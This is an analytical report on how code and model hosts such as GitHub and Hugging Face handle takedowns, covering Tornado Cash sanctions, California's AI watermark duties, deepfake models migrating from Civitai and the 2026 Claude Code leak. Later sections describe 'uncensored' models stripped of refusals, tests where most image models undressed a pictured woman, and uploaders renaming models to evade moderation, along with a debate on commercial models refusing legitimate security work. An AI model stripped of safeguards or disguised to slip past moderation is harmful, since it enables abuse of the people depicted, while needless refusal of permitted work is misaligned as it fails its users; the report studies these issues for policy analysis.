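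Even a careful developer has little information about who is requesting access. Gorwa and Veale noted that hosts did not verify the contact details, and suggested that such a gate might be more "friction theatre" than protection. Someone planning harassment can open an account with a new email address and select "Research" as the intended use. Developers can also block users in the European Union, but Hugging Face determines location from the internet address, which people can disguise with a virtual private network. A gate does discourage casual visitors, and it gives the developer a list of accounts if something goes wrong.

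### After the download

The gate controls only downloads from Hugging Face. Withdrawing access, like a takedown, doesn't affect copies that people already have. Those people can give the files to someone who never applied for access, or upload them to a new page, which has no gate unless they add one.

In 2023, Meta restricted the first version of its LLaMA model to researchers, but somebody soon put it on BitTorrent, a system through which users send files directly to one another. Anyone could then get the model without applying to Meta. Likewise, Hugging Face's gate and later block on GPT-4chan did not apply to the copy hosted by the Internet Archive.

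People can also avoid the access restrictions on a gated model by using a fine-tuned version of it. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray announced two models trained on 4chan posts and published them on Hugging Face. The smaller one is based on Llama 3.1, which is gated, but v2ray's account controls access to the fine-tuned version. Both are larger than GPT-J, which Kilcher used. v2ray left out posts from /pol/, recommended the models only for research and told users to check the output before posting it.

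v2ray made them partly because there had been no serious attempts to train a model on 4chan for a long time after Kilcher's. The block may have discouraged imitators, or few people may have wanted such a model. Those who did could still download the original from the Internet Archive.

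## Government orders and legal duties on hosts since 2022

Two months after Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, US sanctions led GitHub to remove the code for Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned the service on 8 August 2022. Americans may not do business with anyone on OFAC's sanctions list, and the office can fine a company that does so by mistake. GitHub had to work out whether the ban covered a repository of public code.

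### What the Treasury sanctioned

Payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, are public. If Anna's employer pays her in ether, the network's currency, it can see where she sends it next. Tornado Cash is a mixer, software that hides this trail. Anna deposits one ether into a pool where many other people have deposited the same amount, and keeps a secret code. A week later she uses the code to withdraw one ether to a new address. The software checks a mathematical proof that she made one of the deposits, but the proof doesn't reveal which one.

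Thieves can do the same. The U.S. Department of the Treasury said in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, including over $455 million that North Korea's Lazarus Group had stolen. The $7 billion seems to be the total of all deposits, including lawful ones like Anna's.

The pools were smart contracts, programs that run on the thousands of computers in Ethereum's network. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change or stop them. A website gave people an easy way to use the pools, and GitHub hosted the source code. Anyone could study that code or build a similar mixer from it, but deleting it would not stop withdrawals from the pools.

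OFAC listed the name "Tornado Cash", the website and a series of Ethereum addresses. It had sanctioned a mixer before, but never a software protocol that was not a legal entity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022).

### GitHub's removal and partial restoration

Bloomberg News' *Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash's Accounts Are Disabled After US Sanctions* (2022) reported that the project's GitHub page was gone within hours of the sanctions. GitHub also suspended the main developers' accounts. Levin's *Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash Added To US Sanctions List* reported that one of them belonged to Roman Semenov, a co-founder. GitHub said that trade law required it to restrict sanctioned parties and people who might be acting for them.

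But OFAC had not listed any of the developers by name, as EFF pointed out. The listing also left unclear whether "Tornado Cash" meant an organisation, the software or both. This doubt gives a company a strong reason to remove too much, because it could be fined for leaving something up but risks very little by taking it down.

Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, put a copy of the code back on GitHub so his students could read it. EFF represented him and asked OFAC to explain what it had banned.

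On 13 September, OFAC issued guidance that allowed Americans to copy the code, post it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks. They still could not send money through the sanctioned service. In August, the Treasury had not clearly distinguished between publishing the program and using it.

Nine days later GitHub restored the repositories and the contributors' accounts in read-only form, according to Preston Van Loon, an Ethereum developer. Visitors could read and clone the code, but the developers couldn't push changes to it. GitHub may have chosen this because letting people read code is publishing, while letting the developers keep working on it there could count as serving a sanctioned organisation.

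In November the Treasury issued a new listing that described Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of its founders, its developers and a group of token holders who voted on its affairs. The Treasury said it had not sanctioned any of those people individually, so under the listing, writing some of the code was not enough to make someone a sanctioned person.

### The Fifth Circuit and the delisting

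By then Van Loon and five other users were suing the Treasury in a federal court in Texas, where they had filed on 8 September, according to Dechert's *OFAC Sanctions Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). They lost in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024.

The case depended on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, alter them or stop others from using them. It also rejected the Treasury's argument that the contracts were a service, because they were a tool that people used and nobody operated. The judges noted that the contracts had stayed available to anyone with an internet connection despite the sanctions.

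This ruling went further than the 2022 guidance because it covered running software that moved money. But it applied only to contracts that nobody could change, and the court decided the case on the wording of the 1977 law without ruling on free speech. The court said Congress would have to fix any gap in the law.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. It said it was using its discretion and did not concede that it had been wrong. A month later the court in Texas declared the original sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. Semenov, whom OFAC had sanctioned by name in 2023, stayed on the list.

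The developers also faced criminal charges. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions, and a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The prosecutors' case was about a business with a website and a way of earning fees. Neither conviction made it a crime to host the source code, though that may not reassure developers who are considering publishing something similar.

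### Code as speech

EFF argued that the US Constitution protected Green's copy. That argument dates from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California agreed that source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and held that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court reached the same conclusion about source code in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor.

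The government can restrict code even when the code counts as speech. Code can explain an idea, but it can also make a machine do something, and courts give the government more freedom to regulate what code does. In 2001, the New York appeals court accepted that the DVD-decryption program was speech but upheld the ban on it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A law against self-modifying agents would probably be upheld too if it dealt with what the agents do on people's computers, and would be harder to defend if it banned explanations of how to build them. American courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. That question is harder for weights than for source code, because nobody reads weights to learn an idea.

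The constitutional right also restricts only the government. GitHub is a private company, so it can delete a repository for any reason without violating anyone's freedom of speech. A state that tried to stop such deletions might violate GitHub's own rights, because the Supreme Court said in 2024 that choosing what to carry can be expression.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1963, and again in 2024 in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech for them, though they may try to persuade them. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, the Court made such cases difficult to bring. It threw out a lawsuit over officials' contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't link particular removals to particular officials, and the companies had their own reasons to remove the posts.

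If GitHub removed a developer's agent after a phone call from an official, the developer would have the same difficulty. They would need to know about the call, and then show that GitHub would not have removed the agent without it. GitHub doesn't always explain its decisions, as its ban on Nightmare Eclipse showed.

### Government notices and blocks by country

Formal requests are easier to trace because GitHub posts government takedown notices in a public repository. It does this to record "their potential to chill speech", according to a 2021 copy of its policy, and doesn't judge whether the claims in the notices are right. For a request under local law, it asks for a written notice from an official agency that identifies the illegal content and the law it breaks. GitHub tells the affected user, who can appeal, and where possible blocks the content only in the country that made the request.

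In October 2019, for example, Spanish police asked GitHub to remove an Android app that Catalan independence protesters were using to organise. GitHub blocked the repository for visitors in Spain and published the request. People elsewhere could still download the app, and so could anyone in Spain who used a virtual private network. Blocking by country keeps one government from deciding what people in other countries can read, but it does little to stop someone determined to get a program, because the program stays available abroad.

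A country can also block the host. Russia did this to GitHub in December 2014 over a few pages about suicide. Because GitHub encrypts its traffic, Russian internet providers couldn't block those pages alone, so they blocked the whole site. GitHub hid the pages from Russian visitors and got its service back.

Government takedown requests are rare next to copyright notices. GitHub reported at most a few dozen a year under local law from 2019 to 2021. Newer figures are harder to interpret because in 2025 GitHub merged requests that cited a local law and requests that cited GitHub's own terms into a single count of government takedowns received. That total doesn't show how often governments relied on a law rather than reporting a breach of GitHub's rules, as any user can. It also leaves out sanctions, where no agency sends GitHub a notice about a particular repository.

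### California's duty on hosting platforms

California's AI Transparency Act will soon require hosts to refuse certain AI systems. The original Act, from 2024, made large AI companies put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the pictures, video and audio, but not the text, that their systems produce. The mark (a "latent disclosure") contains the names of the company and the system, the time and a unique identifier.

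AB 853, enacted on 13 October 2025 according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), extended the California AI Transparency Act to hosts. It defines a hosting platform as any site or app where California residents can download a generative AI system's code or weights. (The statutory wording is garbled and missing a word.) The definition has no minimum size, so it covers GitHub, Hugging Face and GitLab, and probably a university's download page too. From 1 January 2027, the law bars these platforms from "knowingly making available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures", according to the California Legislature's text.

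An earlier draft was stricter. As of July 2025, it applied to any website that made a system available for use, and a host could break the rule unknowingly, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025). It also banned tools designed mainly to remove the marks. By September, the legislature had limited the host's duty to downloads, added the word "knowingly" and dropped the ban on removal tools, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

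The legislature wanted people to be able to tell real recordings from fake ones. The Senate committee cited fake videos of that summer's protests in Los Angeles and sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes the overall plan as marking AI content as fake, marking much real content as real, and showing both labels online. Neither analysis gives much explanation of why hosts in particular need a duty, but the reason is probably that forgers could otherwise avoid the marks by downloading a system that doesn't add them.

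The Consumer Technology Association, which opposed the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the tools for complying with it were not yet widely available or fully developed. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, screenshots and ordinary image editors can remove a watermark fairly easily, which partly supports that objection.

### The 2026 amendment

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which took effect at once, and announced it with other AI laws in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), does not change the host's duty or its start date, but it widens what the duty may cover. The marking rules previously applied only to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the rules now apply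 to anyone who makes a publicly accessible generative AI system, including a student who adapts an image model and uploads it to Hugging Face.

It isn't clear what the student has to do. The law requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". But many image programs add the mark in a separate step after the model has made the picture, and anyone with the source code can delete that step. Researchers have also built marks into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the mark by training the model further. SB 1000 requires marks only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The most sensible reading is that open-weight developers must include the best mark available and hosts may not knowingly offer models without one. A court could also decide that no mark in an open-weight model is good enough, which would either exempt such models from the duty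 or effectively ban them.

The word "knowingly" protects a host that has never examined a model, but it also discourages the host from checking, because checking would give it the knowledge that makes it liable. Hugging Face could ask every uploader to declare that their model adds marks and then wait for complaints. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. The law counts each day as a new violation for developers, device makers and large online platforms, but does not list hosting platforms among them.

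GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models, campaigned for changes to SB 1000 in June 2026. GitHub's account of their objections concerns licences and doesn't mention the hosting duty. The draft required a developer to withdraw the licence of anyone known to have removed the marks. The coalition replied that open-source licences are permanent and irrevocable, which lets programmers build on each other's work without fear of losing the right to use it. It proposed that developers only inform the people who use their models, as the EU's code of practice on AI transparency does.

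In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) accused GitHub of misrepresenting how free software licences work. He has a point, because the GNU General Public License, one of the most widely used, ends for anyone who breaks its terms. He also argued that the dispute was moot because the AI systems in question were not free software. But many open-weight models have permissive licences with no such termination clause, and for those the coalition's worry was reasonable.

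The coalition got most of what it wanted. Under the final text, a developer who learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks has 72 hours to either end the licence or tell the licensee to fix or stop using the system. A licensee who gets such a notice has 96 hours to report back. If the licensee doesn't comply, the developer must report it to the state's attorney general. Developers have no duty to monitor anyone. The other 2026 amendment to the Act, AB 2713, changes only the section on large online platforms, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2713* (2026).

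### The British offence of making or supplying an abuse-image generator

Britain has gone further than California, which regulates what a tool adds to its output, by criminalising one kind of tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing for creating sexual abuse images of children. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which should be broad enough to cover model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Other sections create matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

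The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, much as GitHub's deepfake rule depends on what a tool is "designed for". A small add-on file trained on abuse images would qualify, but a general image model normally would not, even though people can misuse it. Ministers can also authorise organisations to possess such generators for testing, which matters because a company can't easily check whether its model makes these images without trying to produce them.

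A host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes it or disables access once it does know. The law doesn't require the host to search its site. A report that clearly identifies the file would normally end the host's protection unless it acts promptly. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a companion offence covers generators of intimate images, and both offences apply to companies as well as individuals. DeepNude would be an obvious target of the companion offence.

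The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but many of its provisions take effect only after a separate order. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June as the date the whole Act would take effect. However, the official text of 25 August still marked section 72, which contains the abuse-image offence, as prospective, meaning that it was not yet in force and no start date had been set.

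### Whether any law requires hosts to remove self-modifying agents

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a host to remove code because it belongs to a self-modifying agent. California's duty has not started, and it will concern marks in pictures, video and sound. Inbox-helper writes only text, so GitHub could keep hosting it. The British offence covers an agent only if someone built or adapted it to make abuse images. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, but self-modification is not one of them. Recent laws on the most powerful models, such as California's SB 53, place duties on the models' developers.

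A host might still have to act against such a project for other reasons. If inbox-helper contained stolen code, the copyright procedure would apply. If OFAC sanctioned its developer by name, GitHub would have to close the developer's account, even if the program was harmless. Judging by the Tornado Cash case, a stranger's fork of the same four files could probably stay up, because the sanction would apply to the developer, not the code.

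## Hugging Face's enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, announced a ban on models made to reproduce real people, under pressure from payment processors. Its users began copying the models to Hugging Face, which had made consent a core value of its content policy two years earlier. Neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing such tools, so whether the models stayed online depended mostly on how Hugging Face enforced its own rules.

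### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Many of the files were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-ons that adjust a general image model to reproduce a particular person. They were already common, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face combined.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media reported that users organised on Discord to save them and that their channel had hundreds of members by July. Some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity. The group built a separate website that matched each Civitai listing to the model's new address.

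404 Media used that website to count the copies. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from Civitai, supplied a spreadsheet listing each deleted model's name, old address and hash (a string of characters calculated from a file's contents). 404 Media looked these up on the archive site and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so roughly a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face within about two months. The true share may be higher, because this method finds only the copies the archivists had listed.

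Hugging Face could have used the same spreadsheet to look for copies itself. An exact copy of a file has the same hash whatever its name, so a host can find copies by comparing a list of hashes with those of the files it stores. This misses copies that someone has changed even slightly, but people trying to preserve a model have little reason to change it.

It was less clear how many of the 5,000 broke Hugging Face's rules. The policy banned sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media noted that it did not expressly forbid models of real people. Two of the copies reproduced Vladimir Putin's likeness, which people might want for satire. The vast majority reproduced the likenesses of female celebrities, and 404 Media had previously shown that people used such models to make sexual images of these women.

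### Removals after complaints

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. More than a week later the models were still up, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Transformer found dozens of models with explicit file names, made for use with a pornographic image generator. These were much clearer violations than an unlabelled model of an actress. One was for making sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress. It had been on the site for almost five months, so it was there before Civitai announced its ban.

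Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all the models in its article. By 24 July, the company had removed only some of them. It had not closed the accounts of the most prolific uploaders, who still had many similar models on the site.

A year later, the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of the uploaders still seemed to have their accounts, though with fewer files or none. Transformer also found a user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of public figures, including sitting members of Congress. Hugging Face did not comment before publication.

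Hugging Face removed models after specific complaints, but slowly and incompletely. It seems to have rarely used its power to close accounts. An uploader who loses a file but keeps the account can upload the file again under another name.

### The AI Forensics study

To use a LoRA, a person needs an image model and the software to run it. Spaces, the applications on Hugging Face's site, are much easier to use because they run in a web browser. The company also has more control over Spaces than over downloaded files.

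On 28 July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of Spaces. It examined the safeguards in these tools, the abilities of the models behind them, and what people asked such tools to do.

To study safeguards, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June, up to 100 in each. They had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 Spaces that produced images or video and look for any check the author had written on users' requests or on the results. Only 3%, or about 15 Spaces, checked the results, typically with a ready-made filter that blocks explicit pictures. None checked the requests or the pictures that users uploaded.

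This figure is the share of tools whose creators had added a filter. It doesn't measure Hugging Face's own moderation, but The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) misread it as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforced its policy. The figure also doesn't cover safeguards inside the models, since a model can refuse a request even if the Space around it has no filter.

The researchers therefore directly tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking listed first. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and the same six-word request to make her topless, without trying to trick it. Seven of the nine models complied.

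This shows that a visitor with no special knowledge could find an undressing tool near the top of an ordinary list. It is much weaker evidence about image tools across the site, because the researchers picked the nine most prominent ones, which may differ from the rest. Even if they had picked the nine at random, the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 97%. They also used only one request and one picture, so they couldn't measure how reliably each model complied.

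For good ethical reasons, the researchers did not use a photograph of a real person. But a fake nude harms someone only if it still looks like them, and the study doesn't report any measurement of how well the models preserved the face. The researchers also tested the models outside their Spaces, bypassing any filter that might have blocked the picture. This probably made little difference, because few Spaces had filters.

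### What people asked for

To find out how people used such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face for a week. They presented them as ordinary tools, but every request returned only an error message. The Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

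About 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of these people were women. Children were the targets of 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so a filter for celebrities would miss nearly all the abuse.

The 73% may not be a lower bound for such tools, though the researchers call it one because they had not advertised theirs for sexual use. People who get an error may reword the request and try again, and people refused by other tools may be especially likely to try a new one. To protect privacy, the researchers kept no record of who sent each request, so a fairly small group could have sent many of them. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, a few obscure tools received about 650 requests to undress or sexualise someone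 in one week, which is strong evidence of demand.

### Hugging Face's reply and a possible check

Hugging Face did not answer many questions from WIRED (2026) about its moderation before the magazine first published its story on the study. Some pages that promoted undressing services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face removed them for that reason.

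Senator Maggie Hassan, citing WIRED, described a later reply from Hugging Face in a letter to Delangue that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress released. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan results across the whole platform.

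That is clearly true of downloaded models, because Hugging Face never sees what people do with them. It is less clear for Spaces. Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could easily filter their inputs and outputs. But each Space is its author's own program, so a general filter would have to find the prompt and the picture in many differently built programs.

*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) proposed testing the tools instead of monitoring everyone who uses them. The system sends a Space a picture of a person and a request to undress them, then uses freely available software to check whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use Gradio, a framework that lets other programs send them requests automatically. By August the system had found multiple Spaces that could undress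 people.

The paper acknowledges that its definition of a matching face is somewhat arbitrary and that the system misses tools that generate a celebrity without an uploaded picture. It gives no error rates. The prototype offers a practical alternative to filtering the whole platform for many of the tools that matter most, but it doesn't disprove Hugging Face's claim about such filtering.

Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do with a tool that failed the test. Most of the models in the original study were presented as general image editors, according to WIRED, so removing them would also affect people who wanted to restore old photographs. A better first step would be to make the tool's author add a filter, which about 15 Spaces already had.

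The Next Web reported that open-source defenders argue Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, so the safeguards belong in the models and in the law. That argument is more convincing for downloadable files than for Spaces, because Spaces generate the images on Hugging Face's own computers.

In June 2026 the European Parliament had already approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December if the EU's member governments agreed. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the study's findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

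### Models without safeguards

Hugging Face also hosts "uncensored" models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the site had more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 0.2% of the models on the site. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count leaves out altered models without such tags.

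Hugging Face's ban on content designed for hacking could cover some of these models. In early October the company took down one that its developer had explicitly labelled for offensive cyber use. But it left up similar models from other developers. One of these was described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed it had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

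Critics mainly worry about how easily people can get these models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the finished model to everyone. The Gradient made a similar distinction about GPT-4chan. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, says that open-weight models are now almost as good as the best commercial ones, so people can get powerful tools without guardrails, regardless of their intentions.

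There is some evidence for the danger. In September 2026 Anthropic tested an open-weight model on which several of the altered versions are based. The model wrote working exploits for browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Even that success rate could be useful, because an attacker can keep retrying. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. But the exploit tests covered only known flaws, and none of the tests measured how many people had used altered models in real attacks.

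Defenders of models without safeguards point out that such models aren't necessarily for crime. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Researchers may want such a model to study how refusals work or what a system can do without them. Security staff complain that a model trained to avoid helping attackers may also refuse to help their victims. When intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the guardrails of commercial models blocked the company's analysis of the attack, so it used an open-weight model instead, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

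That incident shows that excessive refusals can hinder defence, but not that defenders need models with no safeguards, since an ordinary open-weight model may refuse less than a commercial one. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a security team's need for such a model is a stronger reason to give the team access than to give it to every visitor. Hugging Face could require manual gating for such models, though the models' developers would still judge the requests.

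### Avoiding the rule with a new description

Suppose Hugging Face removes a model labelled "for breaking into networks", and its developer uploads the same weights again as "unrestricted assistant". The model can do what it did before, but if the label was the only evidence that the developer had designed it for attacks, that evidence is gone.

Running the model would not settle the question, because a moderator would find that it answers every request, which is equally useful to criminals and researchers. Testing is more informative if the developer has also trained the model on attack techniques, because the moderator could then compare it with the original model and see whether it had become much better at attacks but no better at anything else.

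A LoRA of an actress is easier to judge because anyone who runs it will see her face, even if the name "Test model" hides what it does. Hugging Face's 2023 policy also lets the company consider a model's origin and use, not only its name, and the Civitai archivists' website described each model and linked to the copies.

The October removal is close to a real test of whether relabelling a model keeps it online. In November the same developer still had another altered version of the same model on Hugging Face, under a name that didn't mention offensive use. Visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the developer claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. This is consistent with Hugging Face having objected to the label, but nobody has shown that the two versions had the same weights. Other models openly labelled for attacks also stayed up, so developers may often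 not need to change the description.

Some uploaders seem to be getting more careful. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people. The models' sample pictures were suggestive but not nude, and he suspected the uploaders had realised that anything more explicit might attract moderators.

A rule about design can still help, because a model with a vague name is harder for new users to find. The rule works best on careless or boastful developers. To catch the others, Hugging Face would have to test models or look at how people were using them.

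### The missing moderation figures

Hassan's letter asked Hugging Face how many tools it had identified as capable of making intimate images without consent, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. She requested answers by 20 August 2026. Neither she nor the company appears to have published any.

If Hugging Face publishes regular moderation figures like GitHub's, they are hard to find. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts other than small businesses to publish a yearly report on their moderation. Hugging Face is probably too big to be exempt, since Delangue said in June 2026 that its annual revenue was running at more than $100 million, according to Transformer. It may have published a report that attracted little attention.

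Hugging Face's staffing for enforcement is equally unclear. A note introducing a 2024 Teen Vogue article by Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, all Hugging Face employees, mentions "dedicated ethics, society, and legal teams" but doesn't give their size. People in those teams may also spend little of their time reviewing models.

Without such figures, outsiders can see what Hugging Face has left up but not most of what it has taken down. They can't tell whether the 5,000 models from Civitai were a small remainder after, say, 50,000 other removals, or a sign of serious neglect after only 50. Journalists can't settle this, because they look for material the company hasn't removed.

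Without these figures, outsiders also cannot compare Hugging Face fairly with GitHub or tell whether it is improving. They cannot tell how long it usually takes to answer a report, whether it acts faster when the report comes from a journalist, or how often it removes legitimate work by mistake. Mistaken removals matter to security researchers whose models may look much like an attacker's.

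## The Claude Code leak of 2026 and takedowns of whole fork networks

GitHub publishes the copyright notices it acts on, so outsiders can follow its removals in much more detail than Hugging Face's. One notice concerned Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and edits software. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the agent's source code. In response to the notice, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, but it soon restored nearly all of them. An AI-assisted rewrite of the code stayed up and became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. No other case comes as close to testing whether a host can withdraw agent software that many people want.

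### What Anthropic released

The leaked code was Claude Code's agent harness. It does the same job as the first three files of inbox-helper but has about 1,900 files. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that at least some of the product's abilities come from this harness and not from the model. The model's weights did not leak, so anyone who ran a copy still needed access to Claude or a different model.

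The leaked files included an unreleased feature that would let Claude review its latest session for possible improvements and use what it learned in later conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Unlike inbox-helper, though, Claude Code does not overwrite its own program every night.

The code leaked through npm, GitHub's package registry. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program to its original source code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it. Anthropic blamed human error and withdrew the version, but people were already sharing the code.

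### The first two days

Sigrid Jin, the Korean developer behind the best-known rewrite, wrote that his phone woke him at 4 a.m. on 31 March with news of the leak. He did not name a time zone. If he meant US Eastern time, which fits reports that Shou found the file on Tuesday morning, events went roughly like this:

- **Hour 0:** News of the leak was spreading. Within hours, people had put copies of the code on GitHub.
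- **About hour 3:** Jin published a version in the programming language Python "before the sun came up", according to his account in instructkr (2026), *Rewriting Project Claw Code*. It had 50,000 stars two hours later.
- **Hour 10:** Nolan's article appeared, with Anthropic's confirmation of the leak.
- **By hour 33:** Anthropic had sent its notice and GitHub had disabled about 8,100 repositories. Readers were discussing a Wall Street Journal report of the removals under Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) by early afternoon on 1 April.
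- **Within hours of the removals:** Anthropic withdrew most of its request, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

The Journal reported that the rewrite came after the takedown request, but Jin wrote that it came before. He said his girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code on his computer. In both accounts, fear of a legal response encouraged the rewrite.

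### How a notice reaches forks that nobody has checked

When GitHub disabled a repository, it used to disable all the forks automatically. It stopped because forks can differ from the original in important ways, according to its *A Better DMCA Process*. GitHub now splits up the fork network if necessary, so that forks the complainant hasn't named can stay online.

Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the complainant has to investigate the forks and name each one that infringes. GitHub does not investigate them itself. It makes exceptions in these situations:

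- People are actively forking a repository that allegedly infringes as a whole, and the complainant has named every fork that exists when they send the notice. GitHub then also disables any forks that appear before it acts.
- The network has more than 100 repositories, and the complainant has reviewed a representative number of forks. GitHub may disable the whole network if the complainant also states a belief that "all or most" of the forks infringe as much as the original does.

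Anthropic's notices of March 2025, probably about an earlier leak of Claude Code, include an example of each. For one, people were still forking the code and Anthropic had named all the known forks, so GitHub (2025) applied the notice to the whole network of 15 repositories. For the other, GitHub (2025) used the rule for large networks and applied the notice to 438 repositories.

Besides the usual contents of a DMCA notice, every complainant must explain how the repository's owner could fix the problem and confirm that they have considered fair use. They also swear under penalty of perjury that the notice is accurate and that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*. This oath covers the statement about a large network too.

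The policy does not specify how many forks count as a representative number. And because the statement is about "all or most" forks, it can be true of a network of 8,100 even if nearly half of them, about 4,000, contain nothing infringing.

When a complaint concerns only some of a repository's files, GitHub normally gives the owner about one business day to remove them. It skips this step, and so acts faster, when the complainant alleges that the entire repository infringes.

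### From 8,100 repositories to 97

Anthropic complained that the entire nirholas/claude-code repository infringed and that most of its forks infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore disabled the whole network, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported.

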